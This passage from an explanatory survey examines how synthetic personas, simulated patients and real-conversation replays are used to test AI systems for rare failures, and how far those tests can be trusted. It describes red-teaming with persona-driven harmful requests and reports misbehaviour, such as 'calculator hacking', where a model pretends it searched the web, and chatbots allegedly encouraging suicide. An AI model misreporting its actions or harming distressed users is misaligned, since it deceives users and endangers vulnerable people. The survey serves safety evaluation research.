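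Deng and colleagues accept that generated personas only approximate real perspectives, so they also built a version in which people write their own. They tried it with 11 people working in industry, who found the results useful and said the AI's suggestions led them to ideas they would not otherwise have had. Participants were less willing to make a request more harmful when they wrote the persona in the first person. Human red-teamers can therefore leave gaps in testing too, even if they know the group better than a model does.

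### Forecasting rare failures from small samples

A tester can sometimes estimate a rare risk without seeing a failure. Because the same request can produce different replies, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a request's elicitation probability $p$ as the chance that a reply shows the unwanted behaviour. If $p$ is 0.1%, the request will almost always look safe when tested once, but a tester can measure $p$ by sampling many replies or, for some behaviours, by reading it directly from the model's output probabilities.

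They convert each probability into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$. Among the highest-scoring requests, the logarithm of the share of requests that score above $\psi$ should fall roughly in a straight line:

$$\log S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

They fit the line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to rarer requests. In this invented example, the method uses the first two rows to predict the others:

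| How rare the request is | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.56% (forecast) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.1% (forecast) |

In a test on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to predict the highest elicitation probability among 90,000. 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their main tests, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the requests instead of only the riskiest, underestimated it 72% of the time.

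These forecasts assume that the test and deployment requests come from the same distribution. This was true by design in the experiments, because the same language model wrote both sets from the same prompt. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distributions differ.

The forecast can be far too low even when the generator produces a rare subgroup in the right proportion. Suppose that one request in 1,000 comes from a group whose requests have an elicitation probability of 20%, and that the table describes everyone else. A test of 1,000 requests will include nobody from the group 37% of the time. The forecast for the riskiest request in 10,000 would then be about 0.56%, while the true figure would be 20%. If the generator never produces the group, this error will occur in every test, however many requests it includes.

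Testers could apply the method to one group at a time by generating thousands of requests from simulated members. That would stop the majority from determining the forecast, but the simulated members would still have to resemble the real ones, particularly those who make the riskiest requests.

### Tests built from real conversations

Companies with existing users can test a new model on real conversations instead of simulating users. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI takes real ChatGPT conversations, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. A grader model then checks the reply for about 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The misspellings, vague requests and distress in these conversations come from real people. The method can't show how those people would have reacted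 to the new reply, although simulating further turns did not noticeably improve the estimates in preliminary experiments.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5 models. They compared their predictions with those from OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are real requests that had previously caused failures. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half, their method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, and the challenging prompts did so in 7. This shows that a test made of difficult prompts can be a poor guide to frequency even when every prompt is real. It doesn't show that real users are better than simulated ones, because both tests used real conversations.

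For GPT-5.4, the method was no better on average than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model, and that assumption gave a closer estimate in 9 of 20 categories. The method's worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the test software and the real product, not to changes in what users asked.

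Real traffic has coverage problems too. The sample excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who did not let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. People who discuss a crisis may be especially likely to choose a temporary chat, although the study doesn't measure this. Very rare failures are also hard to find, since a sample of 1 million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing a failure that happens once in 10 million.

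Outside testers can try the same method with public data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection that volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024. Nearly all the predicted rates were within a factor of 11 of the real ones. Williams and colleagues found that predictions were off by an average factor of 2.4 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations. The predictions were much worse for failures related to tool use, which hardly appear in the older data.

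Sheahan and Carroll also made the most direct comparison between real conversations and synthetic scenarios. They had GPT-5.4 judge how often 15 models misbehaved on WildChat, then compared the ranking with published Petri scores for the 11 models that appeared in both. The two rankings matched on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models. This match is striking because Petri uses invented, elaborate high-stakes situations, while about two-thirds of the WildChat conversations had at most two user messages.

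One explanation is that behaviour in ordinary conversations predicts behaviour in high-stakes ones. Sheahan and Carroll consider it equally possible that common faults, such as making things up or agreeing to too much, largely determine Petri's overall score. Under either explanation, the agreement is between aggregate scores, so two tests could rank models identically while both leave out the same rare subgroup.

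Real conversations help with small groups because they may include people nobody thought to include. If a group accounts for 0.1% of conversations, a sample of 100,000 would contain about 100 of them, and a 20% failure rate would produce about 20 failures. Both studies break down their results by kind of misbehaviour rather than kind of user, so those 20 failures would be scattered among the others. A reviewer could still notice what they had in common, as the radiologist did with the missing chest drains.

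### Incidents after release

Belli and colleagues cite news reports of several deaths by suicide, including those of teenagers, in which a chatbot allegedly encouraged the person or provided harmful information. They use these cases to argue for better tests, but do not claim that a particular synthetic test missed the failures. To show that one did, investigators would need to know which tests the developer had run, who the simulated users were, and whether more realistic ones would have exposed the problem.

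OpenAI's changes to its safety tests are indirect evidence that the earlier tests had gaps. TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025) reports that the company had found its safeguards less reliable in long conversations. In October 2025, when hundreds of millions of people were already using ChatGPT, OpenAI announced that its standard tests would include emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide. The standard tests had apparently left out whole topics, which is a more basic problem than unrealistic simulated users.

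OpenAI also reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of its tests on suicidal conversations, up from 77% for the previous version, which shows that the company could measure the problem once it tested for it. But testing conversations separately may miss harm that develops over weeks. VERA-MH, for instance, recommends a limit of 30 turns and gives the chatbot no memory of earlier conversations.

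Tests can also reveal such problems before release. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reported that some responses about suicide and self-harm had become worse and that some aspects of child safety needed improvement. It addressed most of these issues by changing the instructions the models receive on claude.ai. People who use the models through another company's app may not get that protection, so a test run only on claude.ai could miss failures that affect them.

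A safety test in English gives little assurance that a chatbot is safe for people who speak minority languages. Belli and colleagues advise against simply machine-translating VERA-MH, because people refer to suicide indirectly in ways that differ between languages and cultures. A translated persona might use an expression that no real speaker would, and a chatbot that recognised it could still miss the expressions real speakers use.

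## Methods for correcting synthetic tests for rare groups, and how well they work

Reweighting a synthetic population can correct its coverage but not its conditional fidelity. In *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, Tigre and Souto (2026) make this point about simulated consumers. If the young city-dwellers in a panel are keener to buy than real ones, giving them less weight does not make them less keen. Most proposed remedies for rare groups aim to improve coverage, which developers can often do without recruiting anyone.

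### Quotas and reweighting

The simplest remedy is a quota, which fixes how many members of a named group a test includes, whatever the group's share of the real population. The tester measures each group's failure rate separately, then weights the rates by those population shares to get an overall rate.

Publishing each group's failure rate matters more than weighting the groups correctly. In the first section's example, a tester who believes that the 1% group makes up 2% of users will calculate an aggregate failure rate of 2.56% instead of 2.28%, but the group's failure rate is still 30%. An outside tester who doesn't know the groups' real shares can still publish that rate.

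Weights are essential for measures that depend on how rare a condition is. Suppose a tool detects 99% of patients with a disease and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. If half of the test patients have the disease, 99% of those flagged have it. If one patient in 2,000 has it, the EU's threshold for a rare disease, only 4.7% of those flagged have it. A hospital that saw only the result from the first test group would not expect about 20 false alarms for every correct one.

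Quotas become impractical when groups are defined by several traits at once. *DischargeBench* (Jang, Jang et al., 2026) tests how well language models explain hospital discharge instructions to simulated patients. It uses 20 cases from each of 16 categories of illness and assigns each of five personalities to four cases per category, so every personality has 64 patients. Each patient also has one of two levels of health literacy, three of education and three of memory for their own medical history. The 320 patients are therefore spread over 90 possible combinations, an average of fewer than four per combination. A tester can set a quota for any one combination, but has to know in advance which one matters.

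### Generators built around rare diseases

*SYNRARE* (Truong and Röttger, 2026) describes a program that turns a Synthea module for a common disease into a "rare variant". The user chooses how far to shift and widen the ranges of values in the module, and how likely each step is to change. At a shift setting of 2, for example, a range of 25 to 50 could become 50 to 75. The paper's one worked example alters bronchitis slightly, with a shift of 1.2. The resulting patients were so similar to ordinary bronchitis patients that Truong and Röttger expect simple methods such as logistic regression to struggle to separate the two groups, but they report no results for any classifier.

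The program generates an invented disease. Truong and Röttger say the data are meant only to show whether an algorithm can pick out a minority that differs from the majority by a chosen amount, not to help anyone understand a real rare disease. The program therefore guarantees coverage of the invented group but doesn't attempt conditional fidelity. It is useful as a preliminary check, because a tool that misses a minority with large differences may well miss one with subtle differences too. A tool that passes could still fail on real patients, whose illness may differ in the order of events or in which tests doctors ran. Synthea also produces idealised courses of disease, without the gaps found in real records.

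A generator can start from real cases instead. In *RareSyn*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues take the record of a patient with a rare disease and find similar records from patients with rare and common diseases. A language model then replaces key details in those records, such as symptoms and examination results, with details from a knowledge graph, a database of how medical concepts are related. The new patients should therefore have recognised symptoms of a real disease. But a knowledge graph holds what people have already written down, so unusual forms of the disease will probably be missing. The rest of a record may also come from someone with a common illness, much as Josling and colleagues assigned rare diagnosis codes to patients from a broader category.

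### Simulated patients with realistic difficulties

Other researchers try to improve conditional fidelity by making simulated users harder to deal with. *VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026) simulates patients with six kinds of difficulty: poor memory, low health literacy, strong emotion, a rambling style, reluctance to disclose embarrassing facts, and fixed ideas from reading about symptoms online. Each difficulty has five levels of severity. In the main experiment, every patient had two difficulties at moderate levels.

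A language model writes each reply, and a second step breaks the reply into medical claims and checks them against the patient's record. For example, "I take my diabetes pill" fails if the record lists no diabetes drug, and the model has to try again. By the researchers' count, this cut the rate of invented medical facts from 24.2% to 6.7%.

Seven openly available models then tried to diagnose 300 patients, drawn from a synthetic dataset and from real emergency records:

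| Model playing the doctor | Correct with clear patients | Correct with difficult patients | Increase in conversation length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 84.5% | 69.2% | 34.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 82.1% | 65.5% | 35.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.8% | 40.2% | 48.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 58.0% | 33.5% | 55.1% |

Models with medical training lost about as much accuracy as general models of the same size. Qwen-2.5-72B's accuracy fell by 9.7 points with one difficulty, 15.3 with two and 18.0 with three. Mansouri and colleagues attribute 43.6% of the failures to replies that misled the model, and 38.2% to everyday terms such as "sugar problems" that the model did not clarify. Developers could train models to ask what patients mean by such terms.

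The drop of 15 to 25 points doesn't estimate the drop with real patients, because the researchers chose the difficulties and their severity themselves instead of matching how often they occur in a clinic. Some of the loss is probably unavoidable, since a human doctor would also do worse with a patient who hides symptoms. A physician and a nurse rated the conversations at about 4 out of 5 for realism, but no real patients took part. The check against the record may also remove a real difficulty. Mansouri and colleagues cite evidence that people sometimes recall medical events that never happened, but their program is designed to block such claims.

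*DischargeBench* varies personality and literacy instead. After each conversation, the simulated patient answers six questions about its diagnosis, drugs and follow-up care, without access to its medical notes. The best of eight models, GPT-5.5, scored 0.72 out of 1 for patient comprehension. All eight scored lowest with distrustful patients and second lowest with anxious ones. GPT-5.5 scored 0.80 with neutral patients but 0.53 with distrustful ones, a gap that isn't visible in its overall score. The overall score also depends on the share of each type of patient in the test. If distrustful patients made up 5% of the test instead of 20%, GPT-5.5's overall score would be about 0.75.

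Two emergency physicians talked to 48 of the simulated patients and agreed at least 91% of the time that a trait came across as intended. This agreement shows that the model follows its instructions, but it doesn't show that real distrustful patients behave the same way. The low scores arose mostly because the simulated distrustful patients did not restate their diagnosis. Real distrust might have that effect, but the model might also be portraying distrust as a refusal to repeat information. Scores for all the simulated patients could also be too high, because simulated readers easily found facts in the discharge summaries that Ma and colleagues tested.

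Jang and colleagues have not compared their results with real discharge conversations, and they present the benchmark as a screening step before tests with people. They also excluded patients with psychiatric or cognitive conditions and assumed that everyone speaks fluent English. The benchmark therefore leaves out some of the patients most likely to misunderstand their instructions.

### Personas chosen for breadth or to match a population

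A developer who writes personas by hand will leave people out, so several groups have automated the work. Paglieri, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Generators*, argue that matching a population's averages is the wrong aim for stress tests, because rare users with extreme behaviour often cause the serious failures. They try to cover the whole range of possible people instead:

1. A language model turns a short description, such as customers of food delivery apps in London, into a questionnaire with two or three dimensions on which people might differ.
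2. A program generates 25 personas meant to spread across those dimensions.
3. A model answers the questionnaire as each persona, and six measures show how widely the answers spread.
4. Another model rewrites the program, and the search keeps the versions that score best.

After 500 rounds, the best programs beat all four alternatives on every measure for ten questionnaires that the search had not used. One alternative was a set of 100,000 personas based on US demographics. Paglieri and colleagues report that their personas also matched real distributions of traits better than personas designed to match them, probably because the usual personas cluster so tightly around typical answers.

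This is good evidence against mode collapse, at least on the dimensions in the questionnaire. Groups that differ in other ways, such as dialect, don't benefit unless a dimension captures that difference. But as dimensions are added, the combinations soon outnumber the personas. Three dimensions with three levels each produce 27 combinations, already more than 25 personas can cover, and ten dimensions produce 59,049. Some combinations may also match no real person, which matters less when searching for failures than when estimating how often they occur.

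Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, take the opposite approach and match a real population. They had a language model write over 160,000 personas from people's blog posts, tweets and Reddit posts. A model took a personality test as each persona, and the researchers compared the answers with those of a million real people. They kept the 70% of personas whose answers were most underrepresented relative to the real ones, then sampled from these according to how closely they matched real answers. The resulting personas were closer to the real distributions than six public collections, all of which differed substantially from the human data.

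The method may remove people in rare groups before the matching begins. Hu and colleagues discarded tweets and Reddit posts under 300 characters, non-English text, posts with violent content, and anyone with fewer than six remaining posts. Each filter has a sensible purpose, but together they make personas less likely to represent people who write little or who describe abuse. Matching five personality traits can't restore the people who were removed. Even a perfect match would only give each group its share of the population, so a sample of 5,000 personas would include about five members of a group that makes up 0.1% of the population.

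A much larger collection partly solves that problem. *MatrAIx* (2026) describes 8.3 billion persona records for testing chatbots, websites and apps, each built from a list of 1,290 possible attributes. Some records come from profiles that people wrote, and others from a graph designed to preserve the links between attributes. If the collection had the right proportions, a group that makes up one in a million people would have about 8,300 records, but the released set of a million would include only about one of them. The graph may also lose combinations of three or more attributes, as in the earlier example of the drug and kidney disease. Only three language models played the personas in the experiments, so even this many records may produce a narrow range of behaviour.

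### Correcting a simulation with a small human sample

All these methods leave the tester unsure how the group really behaves. Prediction-powered inference uses a small sample of real people to measure the simulator's error and subtract it from a large simulated test. Suppose real and simulated members of a group attempt the same $n$ tasks, and simulated members also attempt a much larger set of tasks from the same source. The estimate of the real success rate is

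$$\hat\theta = \bar y_n + \lambda\left(\bar f_N - \bar f_n\right)$$

where $\bar y_n$ is the real success rate on the shared tasks, $\bar f_n$ is the simulated rate on those tasks, and $\bar f_N$ is the simulated rate on the large set. The weight $\lambda$ controls how much the simulation counts. At 0, the estimate uses only the human data. The original version of the method sets it to 1, and a later version chooses the value that should make the estimate most precise.

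Suppose real members succeed 38% of the time on 60 shared tasks, and simulated members succeed 50% of the time. If simulated members succeed on 52% of the large set, the shared tasks were slightly harder than average for them. The plain correction, with $\lambda = 1$, adds the two-point difference between the simulated rates to the human result, which gives 40%. The simulator's 12-point error cancels out because it affects both simulated rates.

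Whether the correction also improves precision depends on the correlation $\rho$ between paired outcomes, meaning how far simulated members succeed on the same tasks as real ones. If the large set is big enough for its own noise to be negligible, the variances are

$$\text{plain: } \frac{\mathrm{Var}(y - f)}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{best weight: } \frac{\mathrm{Var}(y)\,(1-\rho^2)}{n}$$

With 60 tasks, this gives the following standard errors in percentage points:

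| Correlation | Human data alone | Plain correction | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6.3 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| 0.7 | 6.3 | 4.9 | 4.5 |

At a correlation of 0.3, the plain correction makes the estimate worse, because it adds the simulator's noise to that of the human sample. It helps only when the correlation is above about 0.52. The best weight improves precision in both rows, but the gain is equivalent to only six extra human tasks at 0.3, compared with 58 at 0.7. The simulator saves substantial work only if it already tracks the group well. Reaching a standard error of 3 points would take 262 human tasks without a simulator, 238 with one at a correlation of 0.3, and 134 with one at 0.7.

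### Trials of the correction

Real gains so far are closer to the first row. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, applied the method to 83 questions from two large American surveys, on social attitudes and health. They used census records for the large set of people without answers. Statistical models trained on survey data made the estimates as precise as those from a survey about 7% to 12% larger, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.26 to 0.33. Language models helped less. The Columbia digital twins reached a correlation of about 0.2, which would give a gain of 4%.

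The correction reduces bias much more than it improves precision. Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, simulated answers about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court, then corrected them with 100 human answers to each question. Before correction, the average error of their four simulation methods ranged from 35% to 86% of the true value. The weighted correction reduced this to between 3% and 5%. It improved precision by no more than 14%, while the plain correction was on average much less precise than the 100 human answers alone. The weights on the simulated answers averaged between 0.05 and 0.3, so most of the improvement came from relying on the human answers instead.

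The best weight is harder to estimate for very small groups, because the tester has to estimate it from the same few people. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for normally distributed data, the weighted correction beats human data alone only if the correlation exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$. This threshold is 0.13 for 60 observations and 0.35 for ten, so with ten people and a correlation of 0.3, a tester would do slightly better to ignore the simulator. Success-or-failure results are not normally distributed, so these thresholds are only a rough guide here. The paper also found that using the same people to choose the weight and calculate the result tends to make the confidence interval too narrow. Splitting the sample avoids this but raises the threshold for ten people to 0.58.

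The human sample also has to come from the group in question. Suppose a simulator overestimates success by 30 points for a group that makes up 1% of users and is right about everyone else. Its overall error is 0.3 points, so subtracting that from every group's result leaves the rare group's rate 29.7 points too high. When Krsteski and colleagues applied a single correction to diet data, it reduced the error for six of seven groups but raised it for women, from 4.6% to 7.3%. None of the groups was rare, since the smallest had 717 people.

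### Sharing and allocating human data

A tester who has only a few real people from each of many groups may be able to learn about the simulator's errors from all the groups together. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) presents a method that uses the other groups to learn how to convert the simulator's scores into likely human ones, then corrects the converted scores using real people from the group of interest. This correction keeps the estimate valid for large enough samples even if the groups differ. In a study of whether chatbots changed their answers about the 2024 US election depending on who seemed to be asking, the method narrowed the confidence intervals substantially when human ratings were scarce.

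But they also prove that sharing improves on the ordinary weighted correction only if the relationship between simulated and human scores is curved, because shifting or stretching all the scores doesn't change their correlation with the human results. Converting a single pass-or-fail result therefore can't produce this gain, since any conversion of two possible values is a shift and a stretch. A tester would need a finer measure, such as the simulator's success rate over several attempts at each task.

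Testers can also recruit more people where the simulator is hardest to correct. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) uses past pairs of human and simulated answers to predict which new survey questions will need the most human respondents. The same method could also be used to predict which groups need the most respondents, but a group nobody has studied would have no past pairs to learn from.

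Willingness to take part matters as much as sample size. Tigre and Souto tested a related correction that also models who responds to an invitation. When response depended only on recorded traits, the corrected estimates were close to the truth as long as either the model of who responds or the model of their answers was right. When response depended on the missing answers, the errors remained large and the 95% intervals contained the truth at most 0.2% of the time. Tigre and Souto recommend abandoning the synthetic estimate in such cases. This could happen with people in a crisis, who may be least likely to volunteer when they are in the state in which a chatbot is most likely to fail them. The correction would then treat the calmer volunteers as representative of the whole group.

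### Finding groups that nobody has named

Quotas and human samples require someone to name the group first. To find a group no one has named, a developer can look for failures in real use that have something in common. The radiologist who noticed the missing chest drains did much the same by eye. For conversations, a program converts each one into a list of numbers representing its content, puts conversations with similar numbers into clusters, and calculates each cluster's failure rate. Someone then reads the clusters with the highest failure rates to work out what the conversations in each have in common.

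Whether this works depends on how the program represents the conversations. Suppose a developer divides 100,000 conversations into 1,000 equal clusters. The system fails in 2% of ordinary conversations, but in 20% of the 100 that come from one unnamed group. If all 100 land in the same cluster, it will have about 20 failures, which is easy to notice because a typical cluster has two. If they are spread evenly over ten clusters, each of those will have about four failures, but roughly 140 ordinary clusters will have four or more by chance. Clustering by topic would probably scatter the conversations of minority-dialect speakers, because they ask about the same things as everyone else.

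The developer should also check a suspicious cluster on new conversations, since the worst of 1,000 clusters probably ranks last partly by chance. The method needs some sign that a conversation failed, such as a complaint or a judge model's verdict, so it can miss people who quietly give up. It also finds a group only after the system has failed some of its members. After learning what those members have in common, the developer can recruit more people like them for later tests.

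### What regulators ask for

Regulators mostly ask for representative test data and separate results for subgroups. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires test data for high-risk systems to be sufficiently representative, with statistical properties suited to the people or groups the system will be used on. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration's January 2025 draft guidance on AI in medical devices recommends reporting performance for subgroups, such as those defined by sex, age, race and ethnicity. Neither text sets a minimum number of real cases per group. Reich and colleagues' criteria of fidelity and representativeness do address synthetic data, but they are only advisory.

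A synthetic population could satisfy rules on representation and on reporting results separately for each group even if its minority members behaved like the majority. A regulator could guard against this by asking how many real members of each group the developer used to check the synthetic ones, and how much the two sets of results differed.
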